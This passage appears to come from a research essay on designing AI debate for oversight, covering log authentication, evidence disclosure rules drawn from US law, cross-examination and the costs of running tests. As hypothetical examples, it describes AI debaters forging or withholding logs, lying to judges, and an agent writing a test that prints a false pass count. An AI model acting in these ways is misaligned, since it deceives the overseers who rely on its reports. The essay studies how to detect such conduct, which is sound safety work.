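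Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policy, not answers to factual questions, and their study had no opponent to object to the claims. They also can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Perhaps people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and a judge who did that would reward a debater for inventing more evidence.

Some evidence suggests that models are less accurate when they make more claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 81% of AI claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o in those experiments were accurate when it was prompted to persuade by providing information, compared with 78% under other prompts.

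Under the audit formula, a fixed number of checks deters lying less as a debater makes more claims. Suppose a judge can check three claims at random and one of the debater's claims is false. If there are 12 claims, the judge finds the false one a quarter of the time, and a penalty of more than three times the gain is enough to deter the lie. If there are 37, the judge finds it 8% of the time, and the penalty must be more than 11 times the gain. A word limit helps by keeping the number of claims down. Khan and colleagues' 900-word limit would have had this effect, although they set it to keep the comparison with consultancy fair and to counter the model judge's preference for longer arguments.

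Models can also check claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used GPT-4o to pick out the factual claims in each message and a version of the model with web search to score each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. In an earlier study that used this procedure, two professional fact-checkers assessed a sample of messages, and their judgements correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. This kind of checking can keep up with a debater who makes many claims. But it compares claims with whatever is on the web that day, so it can repeat the web's errors and can't verify a private log.

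If the opponent knows which claim is false, the judge can let the opponent choose what to check, which takes fewer checks than random checking. One check is then enough to expose a lie among 37 claims, as in Irving and colleagues' photograph game, where a player could refute a lie by revealing a single pixel. The opponent's denial is worthless as testimony, but it is useful when it directs the judge to a check whose result neither debater controls. This works only if the opponent has seen the source or can recognise the lie in some other way. If only one debater has the log, the other can do little better than guess.

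### Where the record comes from

Khan and colleagues' quote check worked because the experimenters had their own copy of the story. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an AI agent that compared two versions of a program, only Bob has the log. He quotes a line saying that the new version crashed on the 20 missing files. An automated check can confirm that the line is in Bob's copy, but Bob could have typed it in. The judge needs to know that the log is authentic before relying on a quote from it.

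One option is a signed log. A digital signature is a code computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. If the computer that ran the comparison signed the log, and neither the agent nor the debaters had access to the key, the judge can detect any change Bob makes to it. If the agent held the key, it could have signed a false log, and the signature would show only that the agent signed it.

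A signed log can still be incomplete. If the computer signs each entry separately, Bob can leave some out. To make this detectable, each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if Bob removes one from the middle, the next entry's code won't match. Somebody else still has to keep a copy of the latest code, or Bob could cut entries off the end.

The other option is for a neutral party to keep the record. The computer sends every command and its output, as they happen, to storage that the agent and the debaters can read but not change. The judge then takes extracts from this storage instead of from Bob, and Alice can point out entries that Bob leaves out.

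| Record | What a forger could still do |
|---|---|
| The debater's own copy | Change anything |
| A log signed by the agent | Have the agent sign false entries or leave some out |
| A chained log signed by the computer | Withhold the whole log, or its last entries if nobody else has the latest code |
| A record kept by a neutral party | Do the relevant work on another computer, or corrupt whoever keeps the record |

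For an AI agent's own experiments, a neutral record is usually better, because the developer already controls the computers the agent works on. Signatures are more useful for evidence from elsewhere, such as a laboratory instrument, where the judge can't record events directly. When neither is possible, the party that holds a document can deposit a hash, a code calculated from its contents, before the debaters receive their sides. This doesn't prove that the document is genuine, but it stops a debater from rewriting it undetected to suit the argument.

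Even a complete and authentic log can mislead. The agent could write a test program that prints "162 correct" without opening a single file, and the log would accurately record that output. To catch this, the judge or the opponent needs the program's code as well as its output.

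## Getting withheld evidence disclosed

Checking whether each statement is true can't reveal that a decisive fact is missing. Suppose Alice defends the new version of the data-processing program. Her counts for the 180 files she reports match a genuine log, but she omits that the same log shows the new version crashing on the other 20.

Strict checks on what debaters say may lead them to omit evidence more often, as automatic checking did in the MixTalk game. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not determine which true facts the debaters showed the judge.

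### Who has the missing item

Whether an opponent can repair an omission depends on who has the missing item and who would gain from showing it.

| Situation | Example | Can an opponent repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent has the item | Bob has the log too, and it helps his case | Usually |
| Only the withholder has it | Alice has the only copy of the log | No, though Bob can point out that it is missing |
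| Both have it and neither gains by showing it | Alice backs the new version and Bob the old one, but the log shows that a third version beat both | No |
| Both overlook it | The crashes are in a separate error file, and two copies of one model open only the main log | No |

An opponent who has the withheld evidence may still not use it. This happened in nearly half of the failed human debates that Michael and colleagues analysed.

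If Alice has the only log, Bob can say that a log should exist and that she hasn't shown it, so the judge at least knows to ask for it. If a third version is better than both of theirs, Alice and Bob each have a reason not to mention it, so the judge has to ask about it or allow a third answer. When both debaters overlook the error file, penalties for concealment won't help, because neither is hiding it. The judge needs a differently trained model or a separate search to find it.

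### Giving both debaters the files

The simplest remedy is to give each debater every file the other has, so that Bob can quote the crashes himself. A developer who runs both models can copy the files, whereas a court has to get documents from parties who don't want to hand them over.

In US civil cases, lawyers call this process discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets each side obtain any relevant material that isn't privileged, as long as the request is proportional to the needs of the case. The court considers, among other things, how much is at stake, what access each side already has, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Under Rule 34, a party requesting documents must describe them "with reasonable particularity", which is hard for someone who doesn't know what exists.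 Handing over copies of everything avoids that problem, and the burden matters less when a model can read thousands of pages cheaply.

Rule 26 generally protects documents that a party prepares for trial, especially its lawyers' opinions and theories. A debate could similarly have debaters share files, search results and test outputs, but not their private notes on strategy. If opponents could read those notes, debaters might learn in training to keep anything revealing out of them.

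Equal access has limits. If Alice knows a fact only from training, there is no file to copy. Bob may also get a log of a million lines and never find the 20 that matter. Other files may be confidential. Rule 26 lets a court restrict how a party reveals a trade secret, and a developer could similarly let an isolated copy of Bob read the file and pass on only the relevant lines.

### A duty to hand over evidence

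Another option is to require debaters to disclose evidence without being asked. How much this helps depends on which evidence the requirement covers. Rule 26(a)(1) requires each side to disclose the documents that it "may use to support its claims or defenses". Alice does not intend to use the record of the crashes, so she could withhold it in a debate that copied this rule. In court, the other side would have to ask for it.

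American prosecutors do have a duty to disclose evidence that harms their case. Douglas (1963) set out this duty for the Supreme Court in *Brady v. Maryland*. Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said his companion, Boblit, had done the killing. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after a jury had convicted him, he had been sentenced to death, and an appeal court had upheld the conviction.

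The Court held that the prosecution violates due process if it withholds favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". Douglas explained that the rule is meant to avoid an unfair trial, not to punish society for a prosecutor's misdeeds. Brady got a new hearing on his punishment but not on his guilt, because the state court had found that nothing in the withheld confession could reduce his crime below first-degree murder.

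The Brady duty is a better model for AI debate than Rule 26(a)(1). It doesn't depend on motive, which is useful because it may be hard to tell whether a model hid a file or failed to see that it mattered. It also suggests a sensible remedy, rerunning the debate with the evidence included, which is far cheaper than retrying a case. But somebody has to discover the omission first. The duty would not have helped Brady if Boblit's statement had never surfaced.

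A debater with a side to defend is also a poor judge of what would help its opponent. Courts face a similar problem when a party claims a document is privileged. Rule 26(b)(5) requires the party to describe what it is withholding in enough detail for others to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. In a debate, a program could list every file a debater opened and every search it ran. Bob and the judge would then see that Alice had opened an error file and never mentioned it.

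A party might also comply but hide the crucial page among thousands of others. Rule 34 limits this by requiring parties to produce documents as they normally keep them, or to organise and label them to match the request.

A party might also avoid looking for unfavorable evidence. Under Rule 26, an incomplete investigation does not excuse a failure to disclose, and whoever signs a disclosure certifies that it is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. A party that later finds a material gap must correct it. AI debaters would need a similar duty to search, because a penalty for concealing unfavorable evidence could otherwise train a model not to look for it.

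### Assuming the worst about a missing document

If Alice doesn't produce the log, the judge could assume it would hurt her case. Courts call this an adverse inference. Like unraveling, it works only if the judge knows that Alice has the log or got rid of it.

Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a party should have preserved but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them. If the records can't be replaced and their loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The court may presume the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

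The official committee note of 2015, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 37*, explains that even gross negligence doesn't support an adverse inference, because records lost through carelessness might have favoured either side. In *Carrie Gregory v. State of Montana*, the state's system had automatically deleted surveillance footage, leaving only a phone video that an officer had made of a playback. The trial court imposed a conclusive finding against the state. The appeal court ruled that the trial court had no authority to do so, because Rule 37(e) allows such a sanction only on a finding of intent.

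A small calculation shows why the cause of the loss matters. Suppose a log is equally likely to help or harm Alice. An accident destroys it with probability c, whatever it contains. If it survives and is harmful, Alice deletes it with probability d. When the judge finds that the log is missing, the probability that it was harmful is

(c + (1 − c)d) / (2c + (1 − c)d).

| Chance of accidental loss (c) | Chance that Alice deletes a harmful log (d) | Probability that a missing log was harmful |
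|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 52% |
| 10% | 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 10% | 92% |

A judge can learn something from a missing log only if Alice sometimes deletes logs, and can learn much more when logs are rarely lost by accident. A developer who wants judges to draw conclusions from gaps in the record should therefore start by making storage reliable.

Judges can be more confident about evidence that a party still has. Under the 2015 note, courts may still instruct jurors about a party's failure to present evidence in its possession. In a debate, the judge can ask for a specific file and see whether the debater produces it. Without a specific request, the omission may be an oversight, possibly by the honest debater.

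Human judges may draw the inference even when the rules forbid it. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review* (1977), note that European criminal courts may draw conclusions from a defendant's silence while American juries may not, but that nobody has found an effective way to keep the thought out of jurors' minds. This seems to conflict with the disclosure experiments by Jin and colleagues, in which people inferred too little from what a sender left out. Perhaps the results differ because a refusal to answer a question is easier to notice than a fact that nobody mentions.

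### What replaces sanctions for a model

The standard sanction under Rule 37 is to exclude evidence that a party failed to disclose. According to a 1993 committee note in Justia's *Rule 37*, this gives parties a strong reason to disclose evidence they want to use, but no effective reason to disclose evidence that helps the other side. Excluding the record of the crashes, for example, would help Alice.

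If a party fails to disclose evidence that hurts its case, a court can tell the jury about the failure, treat a disputed fact as established, stop the party from contesting a point, or decide the case against it. These sanctions could also influence a model that is trying to win, because they affect the verdict. Other sanctions, such as paying the opponent's legal fees or being held in contempt of court, give a model no reason to disclose.

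Sanctions that affect the verdict have two problems. As with forgery, a debater that expects to lose anyway risks nothing by hiding evidence. And if the honest debater failed to disclose something, ruling against it produces a wrong answer. For the case at hand, it is better to give both debaters the missing evidence and rerun the debate.

Deterrence then has to come from training. A developer could plant a damaging document where the debater will find it, run the debate, and reduce the debater's reward if it doesn't disclose the document. The developer knows the document exists, so they will notice if it is left out. The planted documents would have to look like real ones, or the model could learn to disclose only the planted ones.

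### Cross-examination and questions from the judge

Bob may get the missing fact from Alice by asking what happened to the other 20 files. She can answer truthfully, refuse or lie. If she refuses, the judge has good reason to infer that the answer would hurt her case. If she lies, she replaces an omission with a false statement, which the judge can check against the log if a reliable copy exists. But Bob won't know to ask unless he notices that 180 files is fewer than 200.

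Court rules make it harder to avoid such questions. Under Rule 36, also in the University of Iowa compilation, one party can send another a written list of facts to admit or deny. If the recipient doesn't reply within 30 days, the court treats those facts as admitted. The recipient can claim not to know only after making a reasonable inquiry. When a party asks the court to compel an answer, Rule 37 treats an evasive answer as no answer. A debate could use the same rules with a deadline of one turn. The developer could also ask several copies of Alice the same question without letting them see each other's replies. If she is making up an explanation, the copies may contradict each other.

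Cross-examination can also hurt an honest debater. Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross Examination*, quote the legal scholar Wigmore's warning that a cross-examiner "may make the truth appear like falsehood". They also note that in some legal systems the parties question a witness and the judge follows up, while in others the presiding judge begins. In a debate, a judge who asks questions last can pursue evasive answers, while asking first lets the judge hear an answer before either debater can frame it.

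Questions from the judge have not helped much in AI debates so far. They made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B and left questions out of their main experiment. Neither result is strong evidence about whether questions help when a debater withholds evidence. Both of Khan and colleagues' debaters had read the story, so either could supply the information a question might have drawn out, and Elasky and colleagues' judge saw the whole problem and solution.

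A judge's questions should matter most when only one party has the evidence, but there is little sign that ordinary questions are enough. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges could question the consultant but often failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest one.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count questioning a model as evidence only if it includes a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. In their example, a conference organiser checks a schedule for conflicts by picking one of its J requirements at random and comparing it with fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. A request for clarification can guide later checks, but it doesn't count as evidence.

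A judge who doesn't know what is missing could use the same idea. Suppose the judge knows that the test covered 200 files, picks ten at random, and asks Alice for the result on each. If she has left out 20 results, the sample has a 66% chance of including at least one. With 27 requests, the chance is 95%. The results must come from a record that Alice can't alter, or she could invent the missing results.

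More requests also give an honest debater more chances to make a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the verifier rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, or if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed. Because a single failure is enough for rejection, a debater who responds properly to 99% of requests would pass all 27 only 76% of the time. Allowing a second attempt at each request would raise this to more than 99% if the mistakes are independent.

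### Experiments on adversarial and judge-led procedure

In an adversarial legal system, each side's lawyers look for evidence and present it, while in an inquisitorial system the judge leads the inquiry. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested how these roles affect what evidence lawyers find and what they pass on.

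In one experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about whether a man acted in self-defence when he stabbed a friend who had knocked him down. Each student had five opportunities to buy facts with points, with each fact costing more than the last, and then chose which facts to pass to the judge. The researchers told half of the students to advance one party's interests, and tied those students' pay partly to the verdict. They told the rest to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also told each student which role the opposing lawyer had, and varied how many of the facts favoured the student's side.

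| Facts favouring the lawyer's side | Average bought by partisan lawyers | Average bought by neutral lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones when the facts were against them (p < 0.033). The other two differences were not significant.

The partisans then withheld almost everything that hurt their side. The researchers scored each presentation from 0 (the lawyer passed on the same mix of facts they had found) to 1 (the lawyer slanted the mix as far as possible). Partisans averaged about 0.95 against a neutral opponent and 0.85 against another partisan. Neutral lawyers averaged less than 0.1 against either kind of opponent. So the adversarial role encouraged the losing side to search for facts without encouraging anyone to disclose unfavorable ones.

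An opponent can supply the facts that a partisan leaves out, but the combined evidence may still mislead the judge. When both lawyers were partisans, those with 25% of the facts on their side bought an average of 27.5 facts, and those with 75% bought 17. If each had passed on all the favourable facts they found and only those, the judge would have received about 7 facts for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, so the weaker side would have had 35% of the evidence instead of 25%. A judge in an AI debate who counts quotes could overrate the weaker side in the same way.

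In a later book, Thibaut and Walker suggest that partisans in this experiment who faced other partisans were so motivated that they overestimated how favourable their facts were, and so passed on some harmful ones by mistake. In a review of the book, Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that a lawyer who expects the opponent to reveal a damaging fact may reveal it first to reduce its effect, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record. If they are right, an informed opponent can cause some disclosure before saying anything.

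They also doubt that real lawyers would search harder in weak cases, because a lawyer with many clients might put the effort into cases with better prospects. This objection matters less for AI debate, where the developer can give each debater a single question.

Another of the book's experiments varied only who presented the evidence. Half of the participants first heard about a series of similar cases, most of them unlawful, to bias them towards a guilty verdict. Everyone then heard the same 50 short facts, 25 for each side, from either one neutral presenter or two opposing ones. The bias affected verdicts more when a single presenter gave all the facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people listen more critically when they expect the presenters to be partisan. Having an opponent helped here without uncovering any new evidence.

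Diamond and Zeisel's main criticism is that the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two systems. In real European courts, lawyers for both sides suggest evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. A result favouring the extreme adversarial version doesn't show that it is better than the mixed systems courts use.

Later work doesn't clearly favour adversarial or inquisitorial systems either. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each party and one that takes a neutral average, and find that neither is always better. In the laboratory experiments in *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*, competition between experts helped people make better decisions, although models in which claims can't be verified predicted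 otherwise. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) compared costs and behaviour, and found that litigation spending was lower under the inquisitorial system.

Sometimes the decisive facts don't come out under either system. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) uses experimental data to test Shin's hypothesis that the two systems decide such cases in predictably different ways. An AI debate also needs a rule for deciding them. Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects the claim, which is reasonable when accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one. But when the judge is choosing between two opposing answers, rejecting one means accepting the other, so the judge should also be able to return no verdict.

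The law-student experiment suggests using both roles in one debate. Two opposed debaters would search for evidence, and a third model, with the same files and no stake in the verdict, would list anything relevant they left out. For example, it could report that a third version of the program beat both of theirs. If it came from a different developer, it might also find an error file that both debaters had missed. The debaters should be able to challenge its list, because a model told to be neutral may not be.

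## Collecting evidence that neither debater has

Suppose the agent that compared the two versions of the program never saved its log. Disclosure rules then can't help, because neither Alice nor Bob has anything to disclose. Somebody has to rerun both versions on the 20 missing files. That takes time and money, so the judge also needs a way to decide whether a new measurement is worth having.

### Outside checks in the theory of debate

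Theoretical models of debate often let the judge consult an oracle, a source that answers a question in one step without showing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle mainly to represent human judgement, but the oracle can also return a search result or a sensor reading. Its answers can vary at random because two people may disagree about, for example, whether a study is flawed.

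In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan: find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what is left. Alice claims that the plan leads to a "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and Bob disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time:

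1. Alice states the probability that the next step gives a "yes", given the steps so far.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two and drop any whole number from the total. If either copy chose at random, the result is random too, so neither side can control it.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, she records a "yes" for that step. Otherwise she records a "no".
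4. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate.
5. If Bob stops it, the judge asks the oracle about that one step many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the two are too far apart and wins if they are close.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would call it flawed. Bob objects, so the judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed. The verdict depends on whether about three quarters of them say it is, so nobody has to read the rest of the analysis.

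Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over a long plan, so the theorem requires the plan to be stable. If every oracle probability changes by at most a small amount, the plan's chance of ending in a "yes" must change by less than K times that amount. Suppose a plan accepts a claim only if 100 separate checks all give a "yes". If the chance of a "yes" on each check falls from 100% to 99%, the plan's chance of accepting falls to 37%, so K must be more than 60. A plan that picks one of the checks at random and adopts its answer has a K of about 1.

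The number of oracle answers the judge needs grows with K², regardless of the plan's length. In practice, the number would be impractically large. With K equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step to check Alice's probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem describes how the number of answers grows, and its constants are there to make the proof work.

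Repeated sampling also works better for questions a judge can ask many people, such as whether a study is flawed, than for questions about a one-time event, which the judge can't repeat.

The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify this by pointing out that trained models already know a lot about how people judge things. The assumption is less plausible for a measurement that nobody has made. If neither debater knows how often a program crashes on large files, Alice may honestly state the wrong probability and lose, and Bob won't know which step to challenge. The protocol reduces how much the judge has to check, but it doesn't help the debaters learn facts they couldn't have predicted.

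In the paper's scheme, the judge consults people only during training. After training, the developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. A dispute over missing evidence would need the outside check then too. The paper leaves open what happens if the oracle gets some answers wrong.

### Two ways of counting the judge's work

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the source of the earlier circuit example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the number of bits a judge has to read from the transcript and the data combined. They prove that debate can efficiently decide a problem exactly when this number grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

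If the answer depends on all the data, the number of bits the judge must read grows at least logarithmically with the amount of data. A judge who reads one bit at a time, choosing each based on what came before, has at most two ways to continue after each bit, so across all possible sequences of ℓ reads there are at most 2^ℓ places the judge could look. If each of a million bits could change the answer, the judge therefore needs to read at least 20 in the worst case.

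One of their protocols narrows a dispute to a single fact. The debaters start at the circuit's final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, each picking one that supports their side, until they reach one bit of the original data. The judge looks up that bit, and its value decides the debate.

The judge treats that bit as true. The measure also counts every bit equally, even if one is already in a file and another would take a two-year clinical trial to obtain. A debate with a low count needs few facts from the judge, but those facts may be hard to obtain.

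Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count how many outside judgements it takes to find a flaw in an argument. In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption in a research project. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them meet both conditions.

If the assumption fails this test, fewer than half of the papers qualify. Alice said two thirds do, so she wrongly included at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she included, the chance that it doesn't qualify is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4, so he doesn't need to read the whole field.

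Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers qualify. One mistake would reverse the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can show this. Li, Xun and colleagues consider this a natural restriction on arguments that depend on imprecise human judgements. But Alice's claim could be true, and the restriction would then reject it because checking it takes too much work.

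The number ρ measures sensitivity. If the claim is false, Bob can always choose a sub-claim in a way that gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ is 4 in the two-thirds example and 20 for an argument that depends on 20 separate facts all being true.

Alice may have to break down the chosen sub-claim too, and after d levels the judge settles the one that is left. Bob's chance of reaching a false one is then at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 runs would find a false sub-claim 99% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each level, a complete search would cover 970,299. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better unless it uses some knowledge of how the outside judgements are related.

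| Protocol | What the result counts | What it assumes about the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random oracle (2023) | Oracle answers on one disputed step, which grow with K² | They come from the right distribution, and the debaters can predict it |
| Query complexity (2026) | Bits the judge reads, which grow with the logarithm of the data | Every bit of data is true |
| Sensitivity (2026) | Judgements needed to find a flaw, about ρ^d | Every yes-or-no judgement is right |

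All three results treat the outside source as reliable and available on request.

### Who should search

Finding new evidence takes effort, and a searcher who gains nothing from it may not bother. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why paying two opposed searchers can be better than making one responsible for both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes and extends the model in *Advocates*.

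A decision-maker can choose policy A, choose policy B or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for either policy, both or neither. If the searchers find evidence for only one policy, the decision-maker chooses it. If they find evidence for both or for neither, the status quo is best. An outsider couldn't verify the evidence, so the decision-maker can't write a contract that depends on it and has to base the searchers' pay on the decision instead.

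Suppose that searching for evidence for side A or side B takes £1 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. If one person searches for both and earns a bonus when the decision moves away from the status quo, they will stop as soon as they find evidence for A, because searching for B would cost another £1 and could only lose them the bonus. If the bonus is for keeping the status quo instead, they can earn it by doing nothing. Both problems arise because two conflicting findings lead to the same decision as no findings.

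With two searchers, one earns a bonus only if the decision is A and the other only if it is B. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). A bonus of £4.76 gives each £1 on average, just enough to cover the effort.

A model trained to win a debate is in a similar position, since its reward depends on the verdict. This argument for opposition is about finding evidence, whereas the earlier one was about showing evidence that the parties already had. It assumes that searchers can't forge or hide what they find. But a debater looking for documents that help its case will also find some that hurt it, so debate would still need the disclosure rules described earlier.

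Beniers and colleagues add that timing matters when both searchers work at once. If evidence for A turns up early, the searcher for B can no longer win and can at best return the decision to the status quo. They will then give up unless they are also paid for that outcome. But paying for the status quo means that searchers can also be paid for finding nothing.

Their solution is for the searchers to take turns. The decision-maker sees what the first searcher found before setting the second one's bonus. If there is evidence for A, the second searcher earns the bonus for restoring the status quo, and if there isn't, for winning B. In the example, a bonus of £3.33 (£1 divided by 0.3) is enough. The drawback is a slower decision, or less searching if time is short. This suggests that a debate could let one side search first and reward the other for showing that the question is still open, even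 if it can't win outright.

The law-student experiment described earlier gives some reason for caution about how much opposed searchers find. Lind and colleagues also combined the lawyers' presentations in pairs and counted how many different facts would have reached the judge. Pairs of partisans averaged 18 or 19 facts and pairs of neutral lawyers about 20, which was not a significant difference.

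Pairing one partisan lawyer with one neutral lawyer was a poor compromise. When the facts were evenly balanced, the judge heard a 60% to 40% split in favour of the partisan's side, and the bias also favoured that side when the facts were uneven. A single debater checked by a neutral fact-finder could have the same problem.

### Giving the searchers different evidence

Two searchers who read the same pages may make the same mistakes. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models forecast better when each starts with different documents. Their system, InfoDelphi, uses three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. All three see the half of the documents that seems most relevant to the question, and the system distributes the rest so that each copy gets some that the others don't.

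Each copy makes a forecast, shares its reasons and the documents it cites with the others, and then forecasts again. The copies never see each other's probabilities. The system averages the final forecasts and adjusts them for the models' tendency to overestimate the chance that things will happen.

The researchers used 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, in a new benchmark called PolyGym, and 231 from an existing benchmark, FutureX. Each PolyGym question came with up to 20 documents collected before the answer was known. The scores below are Brier scores, so lower is better.

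| Set-up | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, probabilities shared (the strongest competitor) | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents, only reasons and citations shared | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Different documents, only reasons and citations shared | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| The same, adjusted for overconfidence (full InfoDelphi) | 0.1575 | 0.2006 |
| One fixed forecast for every question | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

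The full InfoDelphi system beat the strongest competitor by 13% on PolyGym and 18% on FutureX. Li, Tao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to splitting the evidence, but the PolyGym results don't support this very well. Keeping the probabilities private improved the score almost as much when every copy had all the documents (0.1649 against 0.1647). The adjustment also accounts for part of the lead, since the version with shared documents and probabilities scored 0.1650 with the same adjustment, which reduces InfoDelphi's advantage to less than 5%.

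The evidence from FutureX is better, because splitting the documents made a significant difference even when the copies shared only reasons and citations. The competitors were weak, since none of them beat a forecast that always gave the overall share of questions that resolved "yes" (the last row of the table).

When InfoDelphi's copies of a model read the same documents and shared probabilities, their disagreement fell by about three quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. The same could happen in a debate if two copies of a model run the same searches, although InfoDelphi's copies were cooperating and had no assigned sides to defend. When the copies did divide up documents, they worked from a set that somebody had already collected, so the study doesn't show that they would have found more by searching separately.

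InfoDelphi also suggests a way to reduce the unequal access to evidence that makes a debater's silence hard to interpret. When one copy cites a document, all the others receive it in full. Debaters could likewise search in different places and then exchange everything they found before the argument starts.

### A protocol for gathering evidence

These ideas combine into a proposed procedure for a debate that has run out of evidence. The individual parts have been tested more than the full procedure has.

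1. **State the crux.** The judge writes down the claim on which the verdict depends, found as described earlier, and both debaters confirm it. In the example, the crux is what the two versions do with the 20 missing files.
2. **Name a test and predict its result.** Each debater proposes a test, and both give probabilities for the results of both tests. Alice says there is a 90% chance that a new run will show that neither version can open the files. Bob puts it at 10%.
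3. **Choose within the budget.** The judge compares what each test is likely to contribute with what it costs.
4. **Have a neutral party run it.** The debaters can comment on the settings beforehand, but neither touches the run.
5. **Log the result.** The neutral party keeps the full output, including failed attempts, in a record that the debaters can't alter.
6. **Resume the debate.** Both sides can argue about what the result means, but they can't change their predictions.
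7. **Decide or abstain.** If the crux is still open and no remaining test is worth its cost, the judge returns no verdict.

Without predictions, the losing side can say it had expected the result. The predictions also help choose the test. If the judge starts at 50–50 and accepts both probabilities, a run in which neither version opens the files would raise the judge's belief in Alice's account to 90%. If both debaters had predicted that result with the same probability, it wouldn't favour either of them.

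A debater who expects a bad result can try to spoil this by predicting 50%. The judge in the 2023 protocol would catch a false probability by sampling many times, but one run can't show that 50% was wrong. The judge could ask for predictions from copies of the models that have no assigned side, as in the search for the crux. Keeping some of the budget for tests that the neutral party chooses could also help, in case the debaters share a mistake.

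A new run only shows what the programs do now. If the original computer had less memory, the new version might have crashed on it but work today, and the debaters would have to argue about which condition matters. If somebody has deleted the 20 files, there may be no useful test. The judge should then abstain, because a verdict would depend on which debater told the more plausible story.

### How much a test is worth

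Suppose the judge has to decide whether to accept an AI system as safe and, after hearing the debate, thinks it is safe with probability 0.8. Accepting an unsafe system would cause a loss of 10 units, and rejecting a safe one would cause a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from accepting the system now and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from rejecting it. Without more evidence, the judge should therefore reject the system, even though it is probably safe.

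Now suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe systems alike. The judge accepts the system if it passes the test and rejects it if it fails.

| What happens | Probability | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system passes | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe system passes | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Safe system fails | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Unsafe system fails | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
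| Total | 1.00 | | 0.36 |

The test cuts the expected loss from 1.6 to 0.36, so it is worth up to 1.24. A perfect test would be worth 1.6, and one that is right 70% of the time would be worth 0.52. A test that is right less than about 56% of the time would be worth nothing, because the judge would do better to reject the system whatever the result.

A second test of the same quality is worth far less, even if its errors are independent. If the system failed the first test, passing the second would only bring the judge's estimate back to 0.8, where rejecting is still the better choice, so the second test can't change the decision and is worth nothing. If the system passed the first test, a second is worth about 0.05. A judge with money left is probably better off testing something else.

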